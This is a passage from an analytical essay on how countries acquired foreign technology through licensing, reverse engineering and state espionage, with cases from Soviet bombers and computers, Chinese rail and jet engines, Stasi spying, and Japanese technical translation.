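China had a single buyer for trains, the Ministry of Railways. In 2004 it invited bids for 140 trains able to run at 200 kilometres an hour. Foreign makers could take part only with a Chinese manufacturer to which they would transfer technology, and the ministry kept the Chinese manufacturers from bidding against each other. Alstom of France, Bombardier of Canada and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won orders. Siemens of Germany held out for a higher price and won no order. In 2005 it offered a lower price and won an order for 60 faster trains.

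Kawasaki's order was also for 60 trains. Three came complete from Japan, six came as kits, and the Sifang factory in Qingdao built the other 51 with a growing share of Chinese parts. The sellers supplied production drawings and trained Chinese staff, but they were less willing to share the control software or the calculations behind the designs. Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, argues that China learned to manufacture foreign trains from the contracts, but that its ability to design new ones came from its own engineers and research institutes. Chinese engineers had already built an experimental train, the China Star, which reached 321 kilometres an hour in 2002.

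In 2010, six years after the first contracts, Sifang put into service the CRH380A, designed to run at 380 kilometres an hour. Kawasaki considered the train a modified version of its own technology and said that its contract allowed use only within China. Chinese officials replied that their engineers had redesigned the train, from the nose to the bogies, the wheeled frames under the carriages. Both descriptions may be fair, since the engineers began with a Japanese train and changed much of it.

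### Why owners sold to future rivals

Competition among sellers is the most obvious reason these deals went ahead. A company that refused to sell to China's railways would have lost the order to another, as Siemens discovered. Central Japan Railway, which runs the bullet trains between Tokyo and Osaka, opposed selling the technology, but Kawasaki went ahead with other partners. Ford was competing with General Motors. The British government of 1946 had plenty of warnings, but it needed exports. A junior minister later explained that refusing the Nene licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time, according to Hansard (1948).

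Sellers also focused on the short term. American Motors was losing money when it went to Beijing, and the Depression left American machine makers desperate for Soviet orders. The income arrived within a few years, whereas a rival might take twenty years to emerge and might harm someone other than the seller. For example, Rolls-Royce earned money by selling Nene engines to the Soviet Union, and British and allied forces later faced MiG-15s powered by engines based on the Nene.

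Henry Ford also had a political motive. He believed that introducing capitalism was the best way to undermine communism, according to Douglas Brinkley's history of the company, cited in *Ford signs agreement with Soviet Union*.

Many sellers also believed that the buyer would stay behind, because they would have a better model by the time it had mastered the current one. They were often right. In 1966, more than thirty years after the end of the Ford agreement, the Soviet Union hired Fiat to help build another giant car plant, at Togliatti on the Volga. The plant's successors to its first Fiat-based model stayed in production until 2012. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union spent $1.5 billion on American and European machinery for a truck plant, according to CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984). The economist George Holliday concluded that the Soviet car industry could not keep up with the West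 on its own. A CIA study argued instead that it had the knowledge to keep up and bought abroad mainly for economic reasons. But the Soviet Union would hardly have kept paying for whole plants if its own industry could have supplied them equally well.

China's state car makers had a similar problem. They earned so much from joint ventures selling foreign brands that they had little need to develop their own. In 2012 He Guangyuan, a former minister responsible for the car industry, compared these ventures to opium. Two of the strongest Chinese car makers today, BYD and Geely, are private companies that Bai and colleagues class as having no foreign partner. The sellers' expectation proved wrong in high-speed rail, at least within China, where their former customers soon supplied nearly all the new trains.

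A buyer that remains behind the seller can also do harm with the technology it has bought. Britain kept a lead over the Soviet Union in jet engines, and Rolls-Royce was already developing a more advanced type when the MiG-15 entered service. But in October 1951, MiG-15s powered by copies of the Nene inflicted such heavy losses on American B-29s over Korea that the Air Force stopped sending the bombers out by day.

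## Reverse engineering finished products

The Soviet Union had bought Nene engines but not the right to make them, so its engineers had to reverse engineer them, working out from the finished engines how to make them. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman 2011), a study of Chinese military aviation, notes that engineers also take products apart for other reasons, such as finding out how to defeat a weapon.

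A copier has to recover both the design and the production process. Engineers can work out most of the design, which is the shape, material and arrangement of the parts, with measuring instruments and a chemistry laboratory. The product shows little of how the factory made the parts, including the temperatures, the order of operations and the tests. Someone who buys a porcelain bowl can measure it and analyse the clay, but has to discover by trial how hot the kiln should be and how slowly to cool it. Even the design is hard to recover completely from one sample. Measuring a shaft shows how thick it is, but not how much the thickness can vary before the machine fails.

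### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 the Soviet Union had nothing like the American B-29, a long-range bomber with pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns. It had asked the United States for 120 without success. On 29 July, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Two more landed in the area, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews. It later let them leave secretly through Iran but kept the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

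In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. His engineers dismantled one B-29, kept a second as a reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They weighed, measured and photographed every part and analysed its material. The project involved 900 factories and research institutes and 105,000 drawings, according to *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023).

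Stalin wanted an exact copy because a change to one part could force changes to others. Tupolev also had personal reasons to obey. The police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and he feared that Lavrenti Beria, the security chief, would treat any alteration as treason. When suppliers proposed their own versions of parts, he usually insisted on the American ones.

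But the Americans had designed the B-29 in inches. Aluminium sheet a sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills could not switch to American sizes. Rounding up to thicker metric sheet throughout would have made the aircraft too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak. The engineers therefore had to calculate how strong each piece needed to be and choose its thickness accordingly. They kept the aircraft within 1 per cent of its intended weight, which they could not have done just by measuring the American original.

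Soviet industry could not yet make many of the B-29's parts in 1945, including the plastics, the radar and above all the analogue computer system that aimed the guns. Factories had to learn to make them while they were copying the plane. The engines caused less trouble because Soviet factories had for years built engines under licence from the American company Wright, and had developed one powerful enough to replace the B-29's own Wright engines.

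The first Tu-4, as the copy was called, left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. By 1950 more than 270 were in service. In October 1951 a Tu-4 carried out the first Soviet test of an atomic bomb dropped from the air.

The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the Soviet Union was less than five years behind. But by then piston-engined bombers were becoming obsolete. Boeing flew its B-47 jet bomber in December 1947. The B-29's losses to MiG-15s over Korea suggested that the Tu-4 would be just as vulnerable to American jet fighters. Tupolev's own jet bomber, the Tu-16, began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

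The aviation historian Walter Boyne argues in the magazine's account that the most important result was a modernised aircraft industry, down to the smallest suppliers. This is plausible, since factories that had learned to make the parts could use the same skills on later aircraft. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the Tu-4, because Soviet industry was also absorbing German technology in the same years.

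### The ES EVM computers

Until the late 1960s the Soviet Union mostly designed its own computers. The best of them, the BESM-6, came close to the Western state of the art, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). But Soviet factories built many incompatible types and supplied little software. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a range of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. By 1967 the Soviet leadership had concluded that its efforts to speed up computer production were failing and the gap with the West was growing.

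That year the government began a project for a similar range, and by 1969 it had settled on IBM's design. Five East European allies joined. The computers were called the ES EVM, from the Russian for "Unified System of Electronic Computers", or Ryad ("series"). The planners hoped to have 35,000 in operation by 1980.

They mainly copied the System/360's architecture, including its instruction set, the list of basic operations that programs can use. Two computers with the same instruction set can in principle run the same programs even if their circuits differ. Patents did not protect a computer's architecture, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, and some Western companies had already built computers with IBM's architecture.

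The main argument for copying IBM's design was the software that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. Many of these programs were in the public domain. Soviet organisations legally owned some IBM computers and could take part in SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. The design also carried little risk, because thousands of customers were already using it. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the developers more than the IBM machines they studied. Manuals can explain the purpose of a part, which engineers would otherwise have to guess by examining the machine.

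Copying the software saved less time than the planners had expected. Western experts judged that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of its software, breaks each instruction into steps for particular circuits. It was practically useless on Soviet circuits, which ran at different speeds, so the developers had to write their own. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the Soviet ES-1020. Commands stayed in English, so some operators needed a dictionary beside them. By 1980 Soviet programmers had not significantly improved the IBM software. The CIA thought this was partly because they did not fully understand why IBM had structured it that way.

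The difficulty with chips was producing them. Soviet engineers copied a family of chips from Texas Instruments, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. But the factories had trouble making the chips, and the engineers had to add a transistor to each circuit to match the original's speed. American manufacturers could get that speed by treating selected spots on the chip with gold, which a circuit diagram doesn't show. The CIA estimated that the relevant Soviet production techniques were five to seven years behind. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) quotes William Casey, the agency's director, as saying that Soviet copies of American chips even included the flaws of the samples.

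IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies began producing their copies, the Ryad computers, in 1972. By then IBM was selling its successor, the System/370, which they copied next. The CIA put their overall lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It expected that in the late 1980s they would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of about fifteen years.

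Other estimates differ widely. In 1984 Richard Perle, an American defence official, told Congress that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in computers and microelectronics to three to five years, from ten to twelve in the mid-1960s. Perle wanted tighter export controls, so he had reason to stress Soviet gains. Weiss reports in *Duping the Soviets* that Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by fifteen years. His estimate fits the CIA's forecast, and he had seen Soviet computing from the inside.

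Copying made some lag unavoidable, because the work could not start until IBM had announced a new range. Copying also became hard to stop. Once customers had bought Ryad computers and written programs for them, the next range had to be compatible too, so IBM's decisions continued to shape Soviet designs. It is harder to judge how much domestic work copying displaced. By 1980 Ryad made up essentially all Soviet and East European work on general-purpose computers, although Soviet designers still developed some high-performance machines of their own. Several leading designers, including Sergei Lebedev, who had led the work on the BESM-6, had opposed copying IBM. Some preferred a partnership with the British company ICL, whose engineers could have explained their designs. But computers with a Soviet architecture would have needed chips from the same factories, so they would probably have lagged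 as well.

### Chinese fighters and their engines

China bought the Su-27, a Soviet fighter that entered service in 1985, and built it under licence before copying it. The first aircraft arrived in 1992, and in 1996 Russia licensed the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation to build 200 more as the J-11. Russia supplied kits and manufacturing documents, but the licence excluded the engines, radar and other electronics. Saunders and Wiseman report that Shenyang assembled its first two aircraft so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them, but that by 2002 it was producing high-quality aircraft.

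Shenyang then developed its own version, the J-11B, and replaced the parts that Russia had reserved for itself. When Russia found out, it cancelled the rest of the order, having delivered 105 kits, and for some years refused any major new transfer of military aviation technology. China also built a naval fighter, the J-15, without a licence. It had bought a single prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, from Ukraine around 2000, and the J-15 reportedly flew in August 2009. The J-15's airframe was only partly reverse engineered, because Shenyang's engineers had already spent years building a closely related aircraft with Russian help.

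They had no such help with the engine, the Russian AL-31F. China's replacement, the WS-10, probably also involved much reverse engineering. Engineers first tested it in 2001 or 2002, on a J-11 that kept one Russian engine. The air force rejected the first J-11Bs with WS-10s and had them refitted with Russian engines, according to TWZ's *China’s J-15 Naval Fighter Is Now Powered By Locally Made Engines*. The WS-10 became standard on the J-11B around the end of 2009. That year the head of China's state aircraft company still called engine production a "chronic illness" of the defence industry. One version took twice as long as the AL-31F to reach the same thrust, which could be fatal for a pilot who had to restart an engine in flight.

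Turbine blades were one of the main difficulties. They spin in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and survive because cooler air flows through narrow passages inside them. In the most advanced engines, each blade is a single crystal of metal. A laboratory can identify the alloy and map the passages, but it cannot learn from the blade which furnace settings produce the crystal or which inspections catch a bad blade. A factory that gets these slightly wrong can make an engine that passes its first tests but wears out early. The WS-10 had this kind of trouble, with reports of low reliability and a short working life.

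The engine became trustworthy about a decade after the airframe. By 2021 the air force was using it in the J-10C, which *J-10 fighter gets local power boost* (Arthur, 2021) described as a watershed. The J-10C has only one engine, so a failure in flight usually means losing the aircraft. Operational J-15s began appearing with WS-10s in 2022. In December 2026 China exhibited a J-15T, a newer naval version already in service, with a WS-10 adapted for sea use, according to *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (蕃新聞, 2026).

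Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, doubts that China's reverse engineering of foreign engines contributed much to this success, and credits more recent independent research. In 2016 the government made engines a national priority and merged its scattered engine makers into one company. The WS-10 had been in service for years by then, so some of the improvement may have come from experience in making it.

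### When copying works

Copying works best when engineers can infer from a product how it was made, which depends partly on what they have made before. An aircraft factory that already rivets aluminium panels can see how a rival's panel was put together, but it learns much less from a turbine blade if it has never cast a good one.

Copiers also inherit the leader's past choices, including its mistakes. The designers of one Ryad model, the ES-1050, used circuit boards with twelve layers, which Western engineers had praised in print. American designers typically used no more than four layers for a comparable board, because each extra layer made defects more likely. The Soviet designers may not have noticed that American enthusiasm for boards with many layers had faded.

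Still, some copiers learn enough to go beyond copying. In 1958 a Taiwanese fighter hit a Chinese MiG-17 with an American Sidewinder missile that failed to explode. China gave the missile to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied it as the K-13. One of them, Gennady Sokolovskiy, said the missile was like a university course in building missiles and had changed how they approached later ones. By 2020 China was ahead of Russia, whose designs it had copied, in most technical aspects of combat aircraft, according to RUSI's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*. For example, many Chinese fighters had a modern, electronically steered type of radar that Russian versions of the Su-27 still lacked.

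The nearest counterpart in AI is distillation, which also works from a finished product. AI developers can limit access to their models' answers, much as IBM was limiting what its customers saw in the late 1970s by moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode. The CIA expected the Soviet Union and its allies to respond by spying on IBM itself.

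## State espionage for technology

Engineers who can't tell from a product how it was made may try to steal the instructions. Spies can also learn about a technology before any product exists. The Soviet Union learned in 1941 that Britain was working on an atomic bomb, almost four years before the first test.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies*. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, the security chief, Beria, suspected that the first intelligence reports were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. More reports followed, and over the winter of 1942–43 Stalin started a small programme under the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov.

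The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing information to the Soviet Union. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. That summer its physicists had found that plutonium from a reactor would not work in the simplest design, which fires one piece of nuclear explosive into another. The chain reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. They turned to implosion, in which explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a written description of the implosion bomb, including the sizes of the main parts. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, reported on implosion independently, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched the moulds for the explosive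 charges, so Moscow could check one account against another.

Kurchatov read the first batch of intelligence in March 1943. The British favoured separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through fine barriers, whereas Soviet physicists had expected a centrifuge to work better. Kurchatov added diffusion to his plans. He also found hints that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which would avoid having to separate uranium. He sent questions back through the intelligence service. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York station that a report from Fuchs was of great value, and asked whether he meant fission by fast or slow neutrons. Few of Kurchatov's colleagues knew about the spying. He presented its results as his own ideas or as work from another laboratory, and had Soviet scientists repeat many of the measurements.

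Spies could not supply uranium or the plants to process it. The Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352*, a Soviet progress report from February 1943, describes an installation for separating uranium that was due by 1 January but existed only as a draft. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the situation with raw materials and separation was especially bad. The government gave the project its full support only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima. In 1945 a Soviet search team found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Kurchatov reportedly said this brought the first Soviet reactor forward by a year. The state then opened mines in Central Asia and eastern Europe and built towns around the new plants, often with prison labour.

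Those plants had problems that stolen reports could not prevent. The first reactor for making plutonium in quantity started up in the Urals in June 1948. The aluminium casings around its uranium corroded, and early in 1949 workers had to empty and refill the reactor. Many of them received heavy doses of radiation. The first diffusion plant initially failed to enrich uranium enough for a bomb.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb that was a close copy of the American one. In 1951 the atomic energy committee of the US Congress estimated that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway put the saving at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). A more exact estimate is difficult because the plutonium for the bomb was ready only in June 1949. If Soviet physicists could have found a working design by then without help,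 the description of the bomb itself saved little time, and the earlier reports on reactors and plutonium mattered more.

### Ordering technology from the spies

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was routinely doing this kind of spying for its defence industry. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began giving the West some 4,000 secret documents that showed how the system worked. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, made many of the details public.

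Soviet weapons designers first asked their ministries for particular foreign documents or equipment. The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, combined the requests from twelve industries into a list of requirements. Each entry could include a priority, a maximum price and a suggested source. One entry, for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, listed IBM as the source. The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases. It then assigned the requirements to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), allied services in eastern Europe, and Soviet trade and scientific bodies. The KGB's Directorate T handled science and technology, and its officers abroad were known as Line X. Ministries later reported what they had received and how much it had saved them, and the VPK compiled the results for the leadership every year.

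Soviet officials collected some information openly by buying unclassified reports, searching commercial databases and attending conferences. Official visits gave them another way to collect it. Weiss, who worked on the American response, recalls an agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers. On a tour of Boeing, one visitor had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

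According to Soviet figures published by the Americans, the system collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents between 1976 and 1980. It fully met over 3,500 requirements. Intelligence services met 60 to 70 per cent of these, and about 90 per cent of those Soviet officials considered most significant. Research projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years.

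By the early 1980s more than 5,000 military research projects a year were benefiting. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed four kinds of benefit.

| Effect of Western technology | Projects a year |
|---|---|
| New technical approach in an existing project | About 100 |
| New project on a subject not previously considered | Several hundred |
| Higher technical level | Several thousand |
| Research stage shortened or dropped | More than 1,000 |

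The radar of the American F-18 fighter was one of the biggest successes. Soviet officials estimated that documents on it had saved about five years of development and $55 million worth of research. Their engineers based new radars on the F-18's, which let fighters find and attack aircraft flying below them.

### How far to trust the savings

Nearly everyone who reported these savings had a reason to make them look large. A designer who had asked for an expensive set of documents would not want to admit they were useless, and the intelligence services received copies of the annual report on their own work. The numbers were also hard to check, since a saving was the cost of research that had not taken place. The American officials acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but they considered these figures conservative because they left out capital costs and counted each saving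 for only one year. The officials also had an interest in large figures, since the Pentagon was pressing for tighter export controls.

Even the share of requirements met is uncertain. The Pentagon's paper gives about a third a year, and Weiss gives two-thirds to three-quarters. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 expert-panel report, gives half for 1976–80. Part of the difference may come from the period covered. An unmet requirement stayed on the list, so the share met should be higher over five years than over one.

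Rouble savings are also a poor guide to military progress. The Pentagon paper that reported years saved in research also concluded that the basic time needed to get advanced Soviet weapons into service had stayed about the same. The weapons became more sophisticated, which may have used up the time saved. Better documents did little to improve the factories, where the Soviet Union was weakest.

The 1987 panel treated the Farewell material with caution because of similar concerns about incentives. It still judged espionage the most significant channel by which the Soviet Union obtained Western technology, but estimated that the country was 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses and did not seem to be closing the gap. The panel suspected that reliance on Western technology, much of it outdated by the time it was in use, might even have widened the gap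 in some fields, especially computing. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), written by a second panel, reached a similar conclusion, citing Defense Department ratings in which the United States led in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and 15 in 1990. These findings do not show that espionage failed, because the Soviet Union might have been further behind without it.

Vetrov's documents also gave the Americans a list of the technology the Soviet Union still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey, the CIA's director, that the agency supply the Soviets with altered versions that would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. He calls the operation a great success, but he is not a neutral judge, since the idea was his. He argued that it would work even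 if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then have to doubt everything they had stolen. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which Weiss says ended Line X's operations in Europe.

### What spying did for East German industry

East Germany offers better evidence because much of the foreign intelligence database of its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the database's records of 189,725 scientific and technical items that informants in the West had sent between 1968 and 1989. Each record included the date, the source and keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". They used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to sixteen industrial sectors. About 100,000 of these items concerned computers and electronics.

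They then compared this flow with total factor productivity, the amount a sector produces from given labour and capital. For each sector, they divided the number of items received over three years by the sector's output, and measured how the productivity gap with West Germany changed over the next three years. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, changes that affected all sectors in the same period, patenting in both countries and the initial size of the gap. An inflow one standard deviation above average was associated with a narrowing of the gap by about 7 per cent.

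The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, which makes it difficult to conclude that spying caused the gain. It might have concentrated on sectors that planners expected to catch up anyway, or on sectors they expected to fall behind, in which case a simple comparison would understate the benefit. Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. They predicted each sector's later inflow from the informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi had recruited before it knew how the sectors would develop. They also looked at what happened when a productive informant stopped reporting, which would often have been because of retirement or a lost job, reasons unrelated to East German plans. Both methods gave larger estimates than the simple comparison.

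They also ran the same test on eighteen other developed countries, which received none of the Stasi's information. If the inflow merely reflected what was happening in West German industry, these countries should also have gained on West Germany in the sectors where the Stasi had collected most, but none did.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the final version of the study, concludes that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. In the 2017 version's data, East German industry was only about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989. If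 that figure is right, the spying had raised it from about 30 per cent.

Espionage cost the East German government little. The last head of the foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The Stasi estimated the benefit in the late 1980s at about 1.5 billion East German marks a year, well below the economists' figure, which suggests that the Stasi did not exaggerate. But the economists had to rely on a later reconstruction of East German output, because prices in a planned economy are a poor measure of what goods are worth.

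Most of the items probably made no difference. The Stasi graded many of them for quality and rated only 2.8 per cent of these "very valuable", but those few had by far the largest effect. The benefit was greatest in sectors where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's, and too small to detect where it was furthest behind. In electronics the gap still widened between 1972 and 1989, although the 2017 version estimates that it would have widened much more without the spying.

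The spying also seems to have displaced research at home. When a sector received more stolen information, its companies applied for fewer patents over the next three years. After an unusually large inflow, applications fell by about half the average rate of patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure here, because a company that works from someone else's design may have little to patent even if its engineers are busy. Still, the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar view from the Stasi's files. She argued that the programme ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it.

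One of her examples is the one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Its agents delivered manufacturing information and a chip during 1988, and that September the company presented a prototype to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. The company never managed to mass-produce the chip, which Japanese companies had already done.

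### China and the problem of counting spies

The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is unusually well documented. Xu was interested in the composite fan blades of GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker whose rivals could not match its methods for making them. In 2017 he arranged for a GE engineer to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, and later asked the engineer for design information and a list of the files on his work computer. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he came to meet the engineer. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

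The trial proved that the Chinese state was behind the attempt, whereas state involvement is often unclear in other cases. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) provides the fullest count so far, drawn from court records, government announcements, news reports and cybersecurity firms. It lists 164 publicly known attempts by foreigners to steal business secrets from American companies and attributes 129 of them to China. Of the 164 attempts, 126 succeeded. The semiconductor industry was the most frequent target.

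Not all of these cases are state espionage. Many of the thieves wanted to start a company or get a better job. In one case, a manager at the irrigation company Orbit gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which involved no technology. The count also leaves out undetected or unreported thefts, so the true total could be far higher.

Kao and Tadepalli found that companies' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40 per cent within five years of a successful theft, compared with other companies in the same industry. Companies that escaped an attempted theft had no such losses. Over ten years, American exports of the affected types of goods fell by 60 per cent, but Chinese exports of those goods showed no net gain. The two economists admit that the losses are surprisingly large, and the publicly known cases are probably among the most serious. It is also uncertain whether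 China really failed to gain, because Chinese exports rose after failed attempts, in which no secrets were taken. If the result holds, a theft can badly damage its victim without much benefit to the thief's country.

Counts based on prosecutions also depend on whom the authorities investigate. In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to pursue the theft of technology for China's benefit. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases, many of which did not allege spying. Prosecutors charged academics with grant fraud or with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, charges that did not require evidence of technology transfer. One study that Kao and Tadepalli cite found that 88 per cent of the defendants charged with grant fraud were of Chinese heritage.

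Several of these cases failed. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and in January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative the next month. Critics argued that it encouraged racial profiling and frightened scientists away from legitimate collaboration. The count of 164 avoids part of this problem because it includes only attempts to steal business secrets, but it could still overstate China's share if investigators looked harder at Chinese suspects than at others.

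### What espionage did best

Espionage was most useful for finding out which approach would work. Suppose four designs look equally promising, but only one works, and each takes a year to build and test. A team that tries them one after another will need two and a half years on average, while a team that already knows which one works will still need a year to build and test it. This fits the Pentagon's figures, in which stolen technology saved up to five years on projects at an early stage and up to two years on advanced ones.

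The National Academies' panels also thought that a Western sample could give Soviet engineers confidence in a design, even when copying the sample was impractical. Such confidence mattered to the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb under Beria. By 1949 they had designed a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, but they tested a copy of the American design first because they knew that design worked and they could have been severely punished for a failure. Their own bomb, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much as the copy and had nearly twice the explosive power.

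A technology's owners sometimes reveal this kind of information themselves. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. Within a week, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history that described the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for a bomb, though not how to design one. The Soviet government had it translated and printed 30,000 copies for its scientists and engineers.

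## Why some latecomers could use what they acquired and others could not

Anyone could buy the Smyth Report in 1945, but only a few countries had the physicists and factories to make much use of it. The others lacked absorptive capacity. The term comes from Cohen and Levinthal (1990), who defined it as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially.

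In their view, this ability depends mainly on what the company already knows about related subjects. They cited an experiment in which students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A company's research therefore helps it understand other people's findings as well as produce its own, so a company that closes its laboratory because copying is cheaper may become worse at copying.

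Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could quickly buy absorptive capacity by hiring outsiders, who need time to learn its machines, routines and problems. They also warned that if a company stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may be permanently locked out, because it no longer notices which developments matter and has more to learn each year. East German industry may have run this risk when it patented less in the sectors that received the most stolen information.

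Absorptive capacity is an easy explanation to apply after the event, because a country's success or failure with a foreign technology can be taken as proof that it had or lacked the capacity. A proper test needs a measure of what the recipient knew that does not depend on how well it later did. Cohen and Levinthal's test was indirect, since it looked at how much American companies spent on research, not at what they absorbed. Two historical studies come closer to a proper test.

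### Technical books in Japanese

Juhász and colleagues measured whether people could read about technology in their own language, which is one part of absorptive capacity. They collected library catalogue entries in 33 languages and counted books on industry, technology, applied science, commerce and agriculture, leaving out pure science and medicine. In 1870 someone who read only Arabic had 71 such books, and Japanese readers were not much better off. But the number of technical books in Japanese in the National Diet Library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, a total that only English and French had exceeded in 1870.

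The state did much of the translation. Of the translators whose careers are known, 74 per cent were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a competitor could paraphrase. The translators made new technical words from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for the telegraph. Schools taught people to read, and by 1890 about 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls were enrolled in elementary school.

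To find out whether the books mattered, the researchers had to know which industries could gain most from them. They compared 460 English technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century and sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If manuals on spinning share many words with the patents, the inventions of the industrial revolution were probably useful to spinners. The researchers did not use the number of Japanese books on each industry as their measure, because translators might have favoured industries that were already growing.

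The comparison turns each body of text into a list of numbers, one for every word or two-word phrase. The number is large if this text uses the word often and other texts seldom do. With P as the list for the patents and M as the list for an industry's manuals, the industry's score is

score = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

The top of the formula multiplies the two numbers for each word and adds up the results. The bottom divides this by the size of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), so that long texts do not score higher just because they are long. A score of 0 means no words in common, and 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while lead and spices scored about 0.007.

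Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry with a score one standard deviation higher had export growth about 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, when there was still little to read, exports from high-scoring industries grew more slowly than those from other industries. Measured from 1875 to 1890, the score made no clear difference, but by 1895 the high-scoring industries were well ahead. Neither Japan's opening to trade in the late 1850s nor its change of government in 1868 explains why they pulled ahead so late.

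The comparison with other countries is not decisive. In the 36 other countries and colonies in the data, high-scoring industries on average grew more slowly than the rest. Places that spoke English, French, German or Italian did better than places that did not. But even there, adding up the estimates shows that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth only about 0.8 points a year faster, compared with 12 points in Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it had more left to learn. That is reasonable, but the argument still depends mostly on evidence from Japan.

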